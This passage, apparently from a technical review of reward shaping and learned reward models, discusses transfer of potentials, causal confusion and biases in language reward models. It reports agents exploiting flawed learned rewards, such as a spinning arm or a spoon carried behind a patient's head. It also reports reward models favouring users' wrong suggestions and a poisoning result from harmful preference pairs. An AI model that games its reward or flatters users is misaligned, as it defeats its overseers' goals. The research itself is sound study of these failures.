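The test room was much larger than the practice rooms, but the beacons had the same relation to the target in both. If the first beacon had stood in a far corner of the test room, the predictor would have given the highest values to states near that corner, and the agent would have searched there first. Konidaris and Barto warn that an unlucky set of training tasks could make an agent perform worse than one with no training, although they do not expect it to do much worse. The predictor only sets the first estimate for a new state, so an algorithm that would converge without the predictor will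 still converge.

*Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features* (Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto, 2012) turned these conditions into definitions. A *sensor* is a function that takes the task's parameters, such as a building's layout, and the current state, and returns a number. Distance to the nearest wall is an example, because it is calculated the same way in every building. Tasks are *related* if they share a set of such features, and *reward-linked* if the same sensor also determines the reward in all of them. If one task rewards finding food and another rewards finding water, the same sensors may work equally well in both, but there is no reason to expect values learned in the first to help in the second. The framework does not include a method for finding good shared features, so someone has to design them or learn them outside the reinforcement-learning process.

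### A corridor whose goal moves to the other end

The value function of one task can fail as a potential in another even if the tasks share every state and action. Suppose a corridor has seven cells, numbered from left to right, and the agent starts in cell 4. In the source task, the agent gets a reward of 1 for leaving through a door at the right end. With γ = 0.9, the optimal value is 1 in cell 7, 0.9 in cell 6, 0.81 in cell 5, down to 0.53 in cell 1. These values are the ideal potential for that task, so every correct step has a shaped reward of zero.

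In the target task, the right door is closed and the left door is open. The table shows the shaping rewards the agent receives if it still uses the old values as its potential.

| Cell | Old potential | Step left (now correct) | Step right (now wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | −0.14 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.66 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.59 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.53 | −0.53 | 0 |

Every correct step now has a negative shaping reward. The last one takes the agent out of the corridor and earns the task reward of 1, which raises the total for that step to 0.47. Steps to the right carry no penalty until the agent reaches the closed door, and each push against the door carries a penalty of 0.1. If all the agent's estimates start at zero, trying the first correct step lowers the estimate for that step, while trying the wrong one leaves its estimate at zero.

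Other potentials make the wrong step look even better. If a progress model trained in the source task gives cell x a score of x/7, the shaping reward from cell 4 is 0.07 for a step to the right and −0.19 for a step to the left.

The guarantee for potential-based shaping still holds. With the old values as the potential, going straight to the left door gives a discounted total of 0, and never leaving gives −0.73. But the agent has to reach the left door before it can learn this, and the potential makes reaching it less likely.

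Changing the layout has a similar effect even if the goal stays in place. Suppose a new wall separates a cell from the goal next to it, and reaching the goal now takes 11 steps. The cell's correct value drops from 1 to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, but the old potential is still 1 and draws the agent into a dead end.

Training on both corridor tasks does not help if the only input is the cell number. A model that minimises squared error over the two tasks learns the average of their values, which is 0.729 in cell 4 and 0.733 in cells 3 and 5. A step in either direction from cell 4 then gives a shaping reward of −0.07, so the potential does not favour either direction there. If the input were instead the distance d to the open door, with d = 1 in the cell beside it, the model could learn the potential 0.9^(d − 1), which is correct in both tasks.

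*Learning Potential Functions and their Representations for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Snel and Whiteson, 2014) addresses how to choose between such inputs. It distinguishes representations that compactly describe the solution to a particular task from those that capture what stays the same across many tasks. Its measure, *k-relevance*, is the expected relevance of a set of features over a sample of k tasks. In the corridor, the cell number predicts the value perfectly when k is 1 but is almost useless when k is large. The distance to the open door is equally good for any k.

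Snel and Whiteson prove that, under certain assumptions, k-relevance approaches a limit steadily as k grows. Their method uses this result to extrapolate from a few tasks and choose features for a whole domain. They also compare three functions that the potential could approximate. They find that the best choice depends on the domain and the learning algorithm's settings, so an accurate estimate of a task's values is not always the best potential to carry over. They tested the method on artificial domains, and it assumes that new tasks come from the same domain as the old ones.

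### Meta-learned shaping and its adaptation to a new task

*Meta-learning* trains a model on many tasks so that it needs little data to learn a new one. Zou and colleagues apply it to potentials. They call the shared potential a *prior* because it is the agent's guess about state values before it sees the new task.

Their network has two outputs, a value V(s) for the state and an advantage A(s,a) for each action. It combines them as

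Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − max A(s,a′).

The best action in each state then has a Q-value equal to V(s), so training Q towards the optimal Q-values also trains V towards V*, the ideal potential. In each round of meta-training, the method samples several tasks, collects experience in each and makes one Q-learning update per task, which gives a slightly different network for each task. It then trains the shared network to reduce the squared difference between its Q-values and those of the task-specific networks. The shared potential is therefore a compromise between tasks, and it has the same weakness as the average in the corridor unless the state contains enough information to tell the tasks apart.

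Zou and colleagues use the prior in two ways. With *shaping only*, a new agent with random initial weights learns the task while the potential stays fixed. With *adaptation*, the agent starts from the whole meta-trained network and keeps updating both outputs, first A on the shaped reward, then V(s) towards V(s) + max A(s,a).

In the changed corridor, the adaptation would start at the closed door. The old potential of cell 7 is 1, so the shaped reward is −0.1 for pushing against the door and −0.19 for stepping back. Once the advantages reflect these rewards, the largest advantage is −0.1, and V(7) moves towards 0.9. The overestimate therefore starts to shrink before the agent has found the open door, though it would take many more updates to disappear.

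The first experiments used the pole-balancing task CartPole. Each task had a pole length drawn at random between 0.25 and 5, which changes the pole's mass and the dynamics. Meta-training ran for 500 rounds of 10 sampled tasks each, and the tests used 40 new pole lengths from the same range. The four state variables do not include the length, but one potential can still work for every length because an upright, steady pole is always better than a falling one.

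With adaptation, the median return reached the maximum of 200 after 4 gradient updates on the new task. MAML, a standard meta-learning method, needed 8 updates without shaping. Both methods started from the same meta-trained network, which produced the high initial returns, so shaping can explain only the faster improvement afterwards.

Even without adaptation, the fixed potential helped new agents reach a return of 200, which agents trained without shaping had not reached by the end of the test. Zou and colleagues also tested the potential on a version of CartPole in which the agent chooses the strength of each push from a continuous range, whereas meta-training had allowed only two fixed pushes. The fixed potential again sped up learning, while the returns of agents without shaping at first dropped below 25. A potential that depends only on the state can still be used when the actions change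 in this way, but a Q-value for two fixed pushes cannot be used directly in the new task.

The results do not show how much adapting the potential helps by itself, because the agent also inherited a policy in the adaptation tests but started from random weights in the shaping-only tests. A direct comparison would give two agents the same inherited policy and update the potential for only one.

In the second set of experiments, an agent moved through grid mazes and received a reward of 1 at the goal. The simpler version used 10-by-10 maps without obstacles, which allow 100 × 99 = 9,900 placements of the start and goal. Meta-training used 800 maps. The harder version used 8-by-8 maps where each cell contained an obstacle with probability 0.2, and meta-training used 4,000 maps. On new maps of both kinds, agents learned faster than their baselines, with and without adaptation, although returns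 fluctuated more on maps with obstacles.

The goal moved from map to map, the same change that ruined the potential in the corridor. But here the network's input included separate images showing the positions of the start, goal, agent and obstacles, so the network could learn how value depends on the distance to the goal. On an unseen map, it gave higher values to cells closer to the goal. The new maps came from the same random generator as the training maps, so the experiments do not show whether the potential would work on a much larger map or one with a new kind of obstacle.

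### Correcting the shaping reward in the target task

Another approach keeps a shaping reward that may be wrong and learns how much to trust it. Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, train the agent on

r(s,a) + z(s,a) f(s,a),

where r is the task reward, f is the given shaping reward and z is a learned weight that can differ for every state and action. This creates a *bi-level* problem. At the lower level, the agent learns the policy that earns the most from the combined reward. At the upper level, the method adjusts z so that this policy earns as much task reward as possible.

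In the changed corridor, a weight of −1 would turn the penalty of 0.14 for the first correct step into a bonus of the same size. If z is −1 everywhere, the weighted reward is still potential-based, with potential −Φ. If the weights vary between states and actions, it may not be. With a weight of −10 on the step from cell 4 to cell 3 and 0 elsewhere, an agent earns a discounted total of 7.3 by going back and forth between these cells, but only 2.1 by going straight to the door. The upper level can correct these weights because the back-and-forth policy earns no task reward.

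However, the upper level can correct the weights only after some policy has earned task reward in the target task. Until the agent leaves through the left door, every setting of z yields zero task reward, which gives no basis for choosing between settings. A misleading shaping reward can delay that first success. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) similarly objects that the method needs a useful shaping reward to begin with.

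Hu and colleagues tested the method on sparse-reward versions of CartPole and several simulated robots. They learned the weights in the same task that the agent had to solve, using that task's rewards throughout training, so the experiments involved no transfer between tasks. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) credits the method with exploiting helpful shaping rewards and limiting the damage from harmful ones, but calls for more research on its performance and range of uses. The method also needs extra computation, because the upper level has to work out how a change in z would alter the policy that the agent learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that calculating or approximating this effect adds another level of optimisation.

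*Centralized Reward Agent for Knowledge Sharing and Transfer in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2024; NeurIPS 2025) replaces the weights with a second agent. Several *policy agents* each learn their own task, and a single *reward agent* serves all of them. The reward agent observes a policy agent's state and behaviour, and its action is a number, the *knowledge reward*, which the policy agent adds to its task reward. The reward agent learns to choose better rewards from a shared store of transitions from all the tasks, so what it learns from one task can shape the reward in another.

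During joint training, the reward agent learns from the same tasks it provides rewards for, so it keeps receiving data from every target task. The paper reports that its rewards also help on unseen tasks. The method adds the knowledge reward directly, not in potential-based form, and this reward keeps changing while the policy agents learn from it. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* warns that a shaping reward can hinder the agent while it is still being learned. Sharing a reward agent also does not remove the corridor problem. If the state does not show which door is open, an agent that steps left gets the same knowledge reward in both tasks.

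### Tuning the shaping reward on separate environments

Even if an agent learns its training task perfectly, its policy may rely on details of that task, such as the exact friction of the floor. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) tune a shaping reward to prevent this. Their method, GERS, trains an agent in one environment and evaluates it by its task reward in others. They assume the developer sees only a score from these other environments, not the states and actions. For example, a company might let an outside developer test an agent on a private copy of its computer network but share only the score.

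The shaping reward is a weighted sum of the state and action variables, added to the task reward. GERS searches for the weights with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples candidates from a normal distribution and shifts the distribution towards the best ones. In each generation, GERS samples 60 sets of weights, trains an agent with each set and measures that agent's average score over 25 validation environments. The best agent becomes the starting point for the next generation.

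The tests used four simulated bodies. Training used only the default physics, while the validation environments scaled two physical parameters to between 0.1 and 3 times their normal values: floor friction and torso mass for three of the bodies, and gravity and mass for the inverted pendulum. The 100 test environments came from the same range but were separate from the validation environments.

Usaratniwart and colleagues compared GERS with standard training and *domain randomisation*. Standard training used PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, in the default environment alone. Domain randomisation trained on the default environment and all 25 validation environments, with full access to states and actions in each. The table shows average test returns over five runs, with standard deviations.

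| Body | Default environment only | Domain randomisation | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 | 1,674 ± 177 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 | 3,992 ± 619 |
| Ant | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 | 2,566 ± 373 |

GERS had higher average returns than standard training on all four bodies. It did better than domain randomisation on two and worse on the other two. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but five runs per method were too few for any difference to reach significance. The corrected threshold was p = 0.00625. There are 252 ways to split ten results into two groups of five, so the lowest p-value this two-sided rank test can give is 2/252, or 0.0079. The comparison with standard training reached that minimum for the pendulum and Hopper,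 where every GERS run beat every standard run. GERS and domain randomisation did not differ clearly on HalfCheetah (p = 0.55) or Ant (p = 1.00).

The gains may not come from the shaping reward. In every generation, GERS keeps the best of 60 agents by validation score. Random variation in training makes some agents more robust than others, so selecting the best ones could improve the test results even if all 60 trained on the unshaped task reward. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and propose running the same selection with a fixed reward, which would separate the two effects. The search also never settled on one set of weights, which they attribute to training each candidate too briefly to rank the candidates reliably.

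GERS used no states or actions from the validation environments, but it used many scores from them. A full run of 100 generations tests 6,000 agents for 100 validation episodes each, or 600,000 episodes. It also takes about 490 million training steps in the default environment, compared with 50 million for domain randomisation. The method therefore suits cases where scores are easy to obtain but states and actions are not.

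GERS uses its shaping reward only to train a policy in the default environment, then runs that policy in the test environments without further training. The results therefore do not show whether the shaping reward would help a new agent learn in the test environments. All four tasks also had frequent task rewards. Usaratniwart and colleagues leave sparse-reward tasks, where they expect shaping to matter most, for later work.

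They also tested the policies with the two physical parameters at up to 4.5 times their normal values. Returns stayed high for most of the bodies when only one parameter exceeded 3 times its normal value, the limit of the validation range, but dropped considerably when both did.

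## Tests of which features a learned reward responds to

A reward model, like a policy, can depend on accidental details of its training environment. Suppose a lamp inside the cabinet comes on whenever the drawer opens, and a network learns the reward from images labelled 1 for an open drawer and 0 for a closed one. The network can predict every label correctly by detecting either the drawer or the lamp. If it detects the lamp, and the lamp in the target task has its own switch, an arm can get the learned reward by pressing the switch. The lamp is a *spurious feature*, and treating it as the cause of the reward is called *causal confusion*.

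Training may also settle on a mixture of the two. Suppose the learned reward is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 when the drawer is open and x₂ is 1 when the lamp is lit. In the source data x₁ always equals x₂, so any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent from zero updates both weights equally and ends at 0.5 each, so a lit lamp with the drawer closed gets a reward of 0.5. If x₂ is instead 10 when the lamp is lit, training ends with w₁ = 1/101 and w₂ = 10/101, and the lit lamp alone gets a reward of 0.99. The learned reward depends most on the feature with the larger values, regardless of which feature causes the true reward.

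New data from the source task cannot reveal this problem, because the lamp is still on exactly when the drawer is open. A *saliency map* shows how strongly the output depends on each part of the input, and so can suggest which features to test. It is computed either from the gradient of the reward with respect to each pixel or by blurring one region at a time. Researchers can then test a suspected feature with an altered input, such as an image of a closed drawer with the lamp on. They can also add or remove *distractor features*, inputs that play no part in the true reward, and see whether agents trained on the resulting reward model behave differently.

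### A reward that detected the absence of a goal

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined learned rewards using saliency maps and altered inputs. They trained the reward networks under favourable conditions, by regression on the true reward for transitions from an expert's attempts, so the labels contained no human mistakes.

In the first task, an agent moves around a grid and earns a reward of 1 for moving onto a goal block, which appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The network receives two 11-by-11 greyscale images of the grid, one from before each step and one from after it. To follow the environment's rule, it would have to locate the goal in the first image and check whether the agent covers it in the second. But the gradients were large almost only in the second image. Because an agent standing on the goal hides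 it, Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network output 1 when the second image showed no goal block and 0 when it showed one.

Tests on altered images supported the guess. When the researchers deleted the goal, the output was close to 1, even though the agent had not reached a goal. When they put a goal in both corners and the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0 instead of 1. With many goals in the image, the output was negative.

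Michaud and colleagues then trained new agents in a world with goals in both corners. The learned reward there was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative everywhere else, while the true reward was 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere. Agents trained on the learned reward earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward. Under the learned reward, reaching a goal still earned more than anything else the agent could do. The error away from the goals happened to be negative, and a small positive reward there could have given the agent a reason to delay. Michaud and colleagues expect the learned reward to fail badly in a world where touching some object deletes every goal block, because it would send the agent to that object, where the agent would earn no true reward.

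Their other tests used two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, with a reward of 1 whenever the player scores. Blurring parts of the screen showed that the learned reward depended mostly on the ball in Breakout and on the score display in Seaquest. In Seaquest the displayed score changes at the same moment as the reward, so the network only has to detect a change in the digits. In Breakout the display changes one step too late to be useful. When the researchers removed the display, the Seaquest model's outputs became much noisier, while the Breakout model's stayed the same.

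They also trained agents for 10 million steps with and without the display. The learned rewards all came from screens that included it.

| Game | Return when trained on the true reward | Return when trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |

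Removing the display reduced the return of Seaquest agents trained on the learned reward by 24 per cent. The return of agents trained on the true reward fell by 47 per cent, so the display probably helps the agent as well as the reward model. In Breakout, where the learned reward had not changed, the return of agents trained on it fell by 37 per cent. The paper gives a single figure for each setting, so chance may explain part of these differences. The noisy Seaquest reward was still usable, but it was mediocre to begin with. Even with the display visible, agents trained on it earned less than half the return of those trained on the true reward.

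A change in a model's output does not by itself prove that the reward will fail to transfer. Rescaling every reward changes all the outputs but not the best policy. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may barely change the outputs yet send the agent to the wrong state. Saliency maps measure the size of a change but not its effect on the ranking of policies. Researchers usually have to train an agent on the reward to measure that effect.

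### High test accuracy and failed policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained agents on rewards learned from preferences in three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. They collected attempts of varying quality by making an expert policy act at random between 0 and 100 per cent of the time. They then labelled which attempt had the higher true reward in all 52,326 pairs of 324 attempts, and tested the reward models on 1,770 pairs of new attempts. The models predicted the label correctly for 96.6 per cent of pairs in Reacher, 97.6 per cent in Feeding and 92.8 per cent in Itch Scratching.

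They then trained agents for a million steps on either the learned or the true reward and scored every agent on both. The figures are averages over three seeds.

| Task | Agent trained on | Learned reward earned | True reward earned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| Reacher | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
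| Feeding | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| Itch Scratching | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

In each task, the learned reward gave the worse agent the higher score. Poor optimisation therefore cannot explain the failures, because the agents found behaviour that the learned reward scored above competent behaviour.

The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun. The model had correctly ranked attempts with a folded arm below successful ones, but in the training data faster rotation went with slightly higher reward, and the model gave speed a small positive weight. If that weight were 0.01, it would add only 0.05 to the reward at a speed of 5, which might be typical of the data, but 2 at a speed of 200. A weight too small to affect test accuracy can dominate the reward once an agent pushes the feature far outside its usual range.

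In Feeding, most attempts approached the mouth from the front, where moving the spoon towards the back of the head also moved it closer to the mouth. The model learned to reward movement in that direction but did not learn to reverse the reward once the spoon passed the mouth, so the agent carried the spoon past the mouth and even behind the patient's head.

Distractor features explained much of the failure in Reacher. The true reward there depends only on the distance to the target and the force of the action, but the model also received joint angles, speeds and the target's coordinates. Agents did better as the researchers removed more of these inputs. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the misleading input was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the true reward does use. A designer who supplies only relevant features can still get a model that combines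 them wrongly.

Tien and colleagues also simulated people who make mistakes. Some flipped 10 per cent of their answers at random, some chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, some gave less weight to early steps, and some skipped pairs in which both attempts were bad. Policy performance fell sharply while test accuracy stayed high. With Bradley-Terry noise and with skipping, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels.

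EPIC measures the distance between two rewards, ignoring differences in scale and potential shaping. In Feeding, the reward learned from Bradley-Terry labels was closer to the true reward on the preference data than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 and 0.165), but further from it on the behaviour that agents produced during reinforcement learning (0.164 and 0.130). A larger network also fitted the true reward better on the preference data and worse on the data from reinforcement learning.

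Missing inputs harmed performance even more. In a separate comparison on Feeding, agents succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the reward model received all the features in the true reward, and 4 per cent when it lacked information about the food. In the second case, the arm still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed this information. In Itch Scratching, more data and larger networks did not help, but an extra input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred greatly improved the agents' performance.

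As a remedy, Tien and colleagues penalised agents for leaving the training data, using a discriminator to estimate how far each agent had strayed. The agents exploited the discriminator's errors too, and performance got worse.

HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, was an exception. With 52,326 comparisons, the learned reward gave the agent trained on the true reward a score of 816 and the agent trained on the learned reward only 191. The second agent also did badly on the true reward, but this was because reinforcement learning had failed to maximize the learned reward. Tien and colleagues attribute the better learned reward to the simplicity of the task, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model received as an input. It may also have helped that the comparisons came from a fixed mixture of good and bad attempts. In the retraining experiments of McKinney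 and colleagues, where HalfCheetah rewards failed, the comparisons came from an agent that improved during training.

### Choosing comparisons from a fixed dataset

If a dataset contains a few attempts in which the spurious feature appears without success, or success without the feature, asking about those attempts should be especially useful. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tested this on six small grid tasks. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and calms when it stops. Good attempts end with the agent standing still at the goal, so a model can learn to reward calm water even away from the goal. In the other three, the goal is usually in one place or the key to collect is usually yellow during training, but the test removes this pattern. At most 10 per cent of the attempts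 in the data had low returns, as might happen where failures are expensive.

The IMPEC method keeps a ranked list of attempts. It uses a network with uncertain weights to pick the attempt whose rank would reveal most about those weights. It then asks a simulated person to compare that attempt with others already on the list until it finds the right place for it. Preferences are transitive, so an attempt that beats the tenth on the list also beats everything below the tenth. A full list of 30 attempts yields up to 435 labelled pairs from far fewer questions.

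Both methods had a limit of 300 questions on the simpler tasks and 600 on Lava-Position and Go to Door. The table gives the mean true return over five seeds, with standard deviations.

| Task | Random comparisons | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty (water) | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles (water) | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava (water) | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 | 0.08 |
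| Lava-Position | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch (colour) | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door (position) | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 0.37 |

The standard deviations for random comparisons are large because some seeds learned the right goal and others learned the spurious one. In a further test with 25 seeds, 6 runs failed with random comparisons and 2 with IMPEC (p = 0.08). Chen and colleagues describe the evidence as not particularly strong. They also found that random comparisons became as consistent as IMPEC when given 1,500 questions, five times as many. The simulated people made few mistakes, and a wrong answer could do more harm in IMPEC because the method derives other labels from it. Better questions also cannot help if the dataset has no attempt in which the water is calm away from the goal.

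### Language reward models on other datasets

The following studies also test which features language reward models respond to. These models learn from preferences and score complete answers, not intermediate steps, so the studies do not test whether the models would work as shaping rewards.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others of the same broad kind. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. A small model learned from the dataset's own labels, then labelled new pairs to train a larger "student" model. This setup was a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The table shows the percentage of pairs that models trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset ranked correctly.

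| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher (1 billion parameters) | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Student (8 billion), teacher's labels | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Same student with anchoring | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Same student, dataset's own labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

On Anthropic Helpful, the student trained on the teacher's labels was only slightly more accurate than chance. Better labels raised its accuracy to 61.0 per cent, but the same 8-billion-parameter model reached 72.6 per cent when trained on Anthropic Helpful. Across all pairs of different datasets, students trained on the teacher's labels fell 6.4 points short of models trained on the target dataset. Using the training dataset's own labels would have removed only 1.2 points of that gap, so most of the loss came from the change of dataset rather than from label errors.

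Le and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning moves the model's internal representations towards features specific to the source dataset and away from general ones it learned in pretraining. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = preference loss + λ · (mean squared difference between the two models' hidden states).

The penalty applies only to answer tokens and, in the main version, only to the last layer. It reduced the average gap from 6.4 to 5.5 points. The anchored representations also contained more usable information. A linear classifier trained on them predicted HelpSteer3 preferences 4.1 points better than one trained on the ordinary student's, and Anthropic Helpful preferences 4.9 points better.

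The explanation remains tentative, and Le and colleagues do not claim that moving representations are the only cause. The strongest penalty kept representations closest to the pretrained ones but gave worse accuracy, so some movement is necessary. Penalizing changes to the weights instead of the hidden states worked better on UltraFeedback but worse on Anthropic Helpful. With Qwen, another model family, the anchored student scored 2.6 points below its teacher when transferred from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful. The datasets also differ in several ways. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the labels come from different kinds of judges.

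*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain inverted its preferences in seven other domains.

### Biases in five reward models and a correction

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used altered inputs to test five language reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. To measure the effect of length, they paired correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems, then had a language model pad the correct answers from an average of 171 words to 477 without changing the result. The table shows how often each model scored the correct answer higher. The last column gives the rate for padded answers after a correction.

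| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Long, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones on this task and favoured longer answers. The four newer models favoured shorter ones, apparently because their developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove a preference for length. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" also lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points.

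The correction changes the model's hidden state h, the list of numbers from which it computes the score. Fein and colleagues average h over long answers and over short ones, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p associated with length, which they remove from every hidden state:

h_corrected = h − (p·h)p.

If the score is a weighted sum w·h, the correction subtracts (w·p)(p·h) from it, so the score no longer depends on the component of h along p. The correction also removes any useful information in that direction.

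The length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The uncertainty correction did not change average accuracy, and it almost eliminated the penalty for expressing uncertainty. The length correction built from mathematics problems also worked on the varied texts of RewardBench 2, reducing DeBERTa's correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07. To choose the best of 64 answers to open-ended prompts, however, Fein and colleagues built a new correction from similar prompts, because the data used to build a correction affect how well it works.

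To test for agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues took questions that each model answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong suggestion in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other harm. All five models also gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text in the style of particular language models. The researchers class both biases as too complex for a simple linear correction.

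Correcting one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, a penalty on length during language-model training shortened the answers, but the model became overconfident and its factual accuracy fell. The same paper examines a published correction that removed the correlation between length and reward on the data used to check it. The length bias returned in three of four reward models when the models were used to pick the best of several answers.

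Researchers can only test for a feature they have thought of. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) used an automated search to propose and test candidate features, and found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favours answers with redundant spaces or invented content.

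## Vision-language and progress rewards in games and robotics

A vision-language model could in principle provide a shaping reward for any task described in words, so developers would not have to write reward code or label attempts for each new task. But the model would have to score tasks that were not in its training data, performed by agents that make mistakes no demonstrator made.

### From images and an instruction to a reward

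One method compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a network computes from an image, a video or a sentence. Training pulls the embeddings of matching pictures and captions together. If u is the embedding of the agent's recent behaviour and v that of the instruction, the reward is their cosine similarity,

r = (u·v) / (|u||v|).

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Similar wording can produce similar embeddings even when the outcomes differ. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* gives the example of "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", which differ by one word.

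Agents in long games usually work through a list of instructions. In the two existing methods that the paper examines, the agent collects similarity rewards for the current instruction until they total 2.0, and the system then moves on to the next one. Four steps at a similarity of 0.5 are enough, whether or not the agent has followed the instruction. An error can therefore earn the agent reward and make it skip a necessary step.

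The other method predicts progress. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) starts from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. The model takes the instruction and eight video frames, including the first and current ones, and outputs a probability for each of ten levels of progress between 0 and 1. The reward is the average level, weighted by these probabilities. The training labels for successful demonstrations rise steadily over time. Other progress models score a whole attempt once, at the end.

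### High scores for edited trajectories

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* tests similarity rewards in three games. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari adventure game, for which the researchers wrote 97 instructions. In the Minigrid task, the agent must touch at least three objects in the right order in a set of connected rooms. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game, and its instructions lead to mining a diamond. The paper uses two reward models, Pixl2R, which takes only the current frame as input, and ELLM−, which takes the changes across recent frames.

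The researchers fine-tuned both models on expert play, with 80,000 pairs of behaviour and instruction for each of Minigrid and Crafter but only about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. They then edited correctly matched pairs so that the behaviour no longer fitted the instruction:

- They reversed the frames, which turns climbing down a ladder into climbing up.
- They added "do not" to the instruction.
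- They joined two attempts and their instructions, then swapped the order on one side only.
- They cut off the second half of the behaviour but kept both instructions.

The models gave the edited pairs high scores, although the training data had included similar edits as examples of failure. The evidence is weaker for one other edit, in which the researchers kept both pieces of behaviour but only the first instruction. The agent had still followed that instruction, so a high score was reasonable.

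Agents found such errors during training. In Montezuma's Revenge, they collected rewards across large parts of the screen, even for falling off cliffs.

### Simulated false positives and false negatives

To separate the effect of each type of error from other faults in the models, the researchers replaced the learned reward in Montezuma's Revenge with simulated rewards based on the agent's true position. The exact version rewarded the agent only for reaching each instruction's target in the right order. A second version also gave a small reward for coming within a certain distance of a target. A third rewarded the agent for completing the instructions in any order.

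All agents used PPO, and most also received a novelty reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The task was to get through three rooms and leave by a particular door. The middle column gives the area under the learning curve, which is higher when an agent learns faster.

| Extra reward | Learning curve | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | all failed | 0% |
| Novelty | 0.550 | 100% |
| Exact instruction reward | 0.287 | 100% |
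| Novelty and exact instruction reward | 0.608 | 100% |
| Novelty and reward for coming close | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Novelty and reward in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The reward for coming close to a target sometimes went to agents that were falling past it. Rewarding agents for following instructions in any order did more harm, because they went straight for the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without the key. The novelty reward was not enough to get most of them away from the door.

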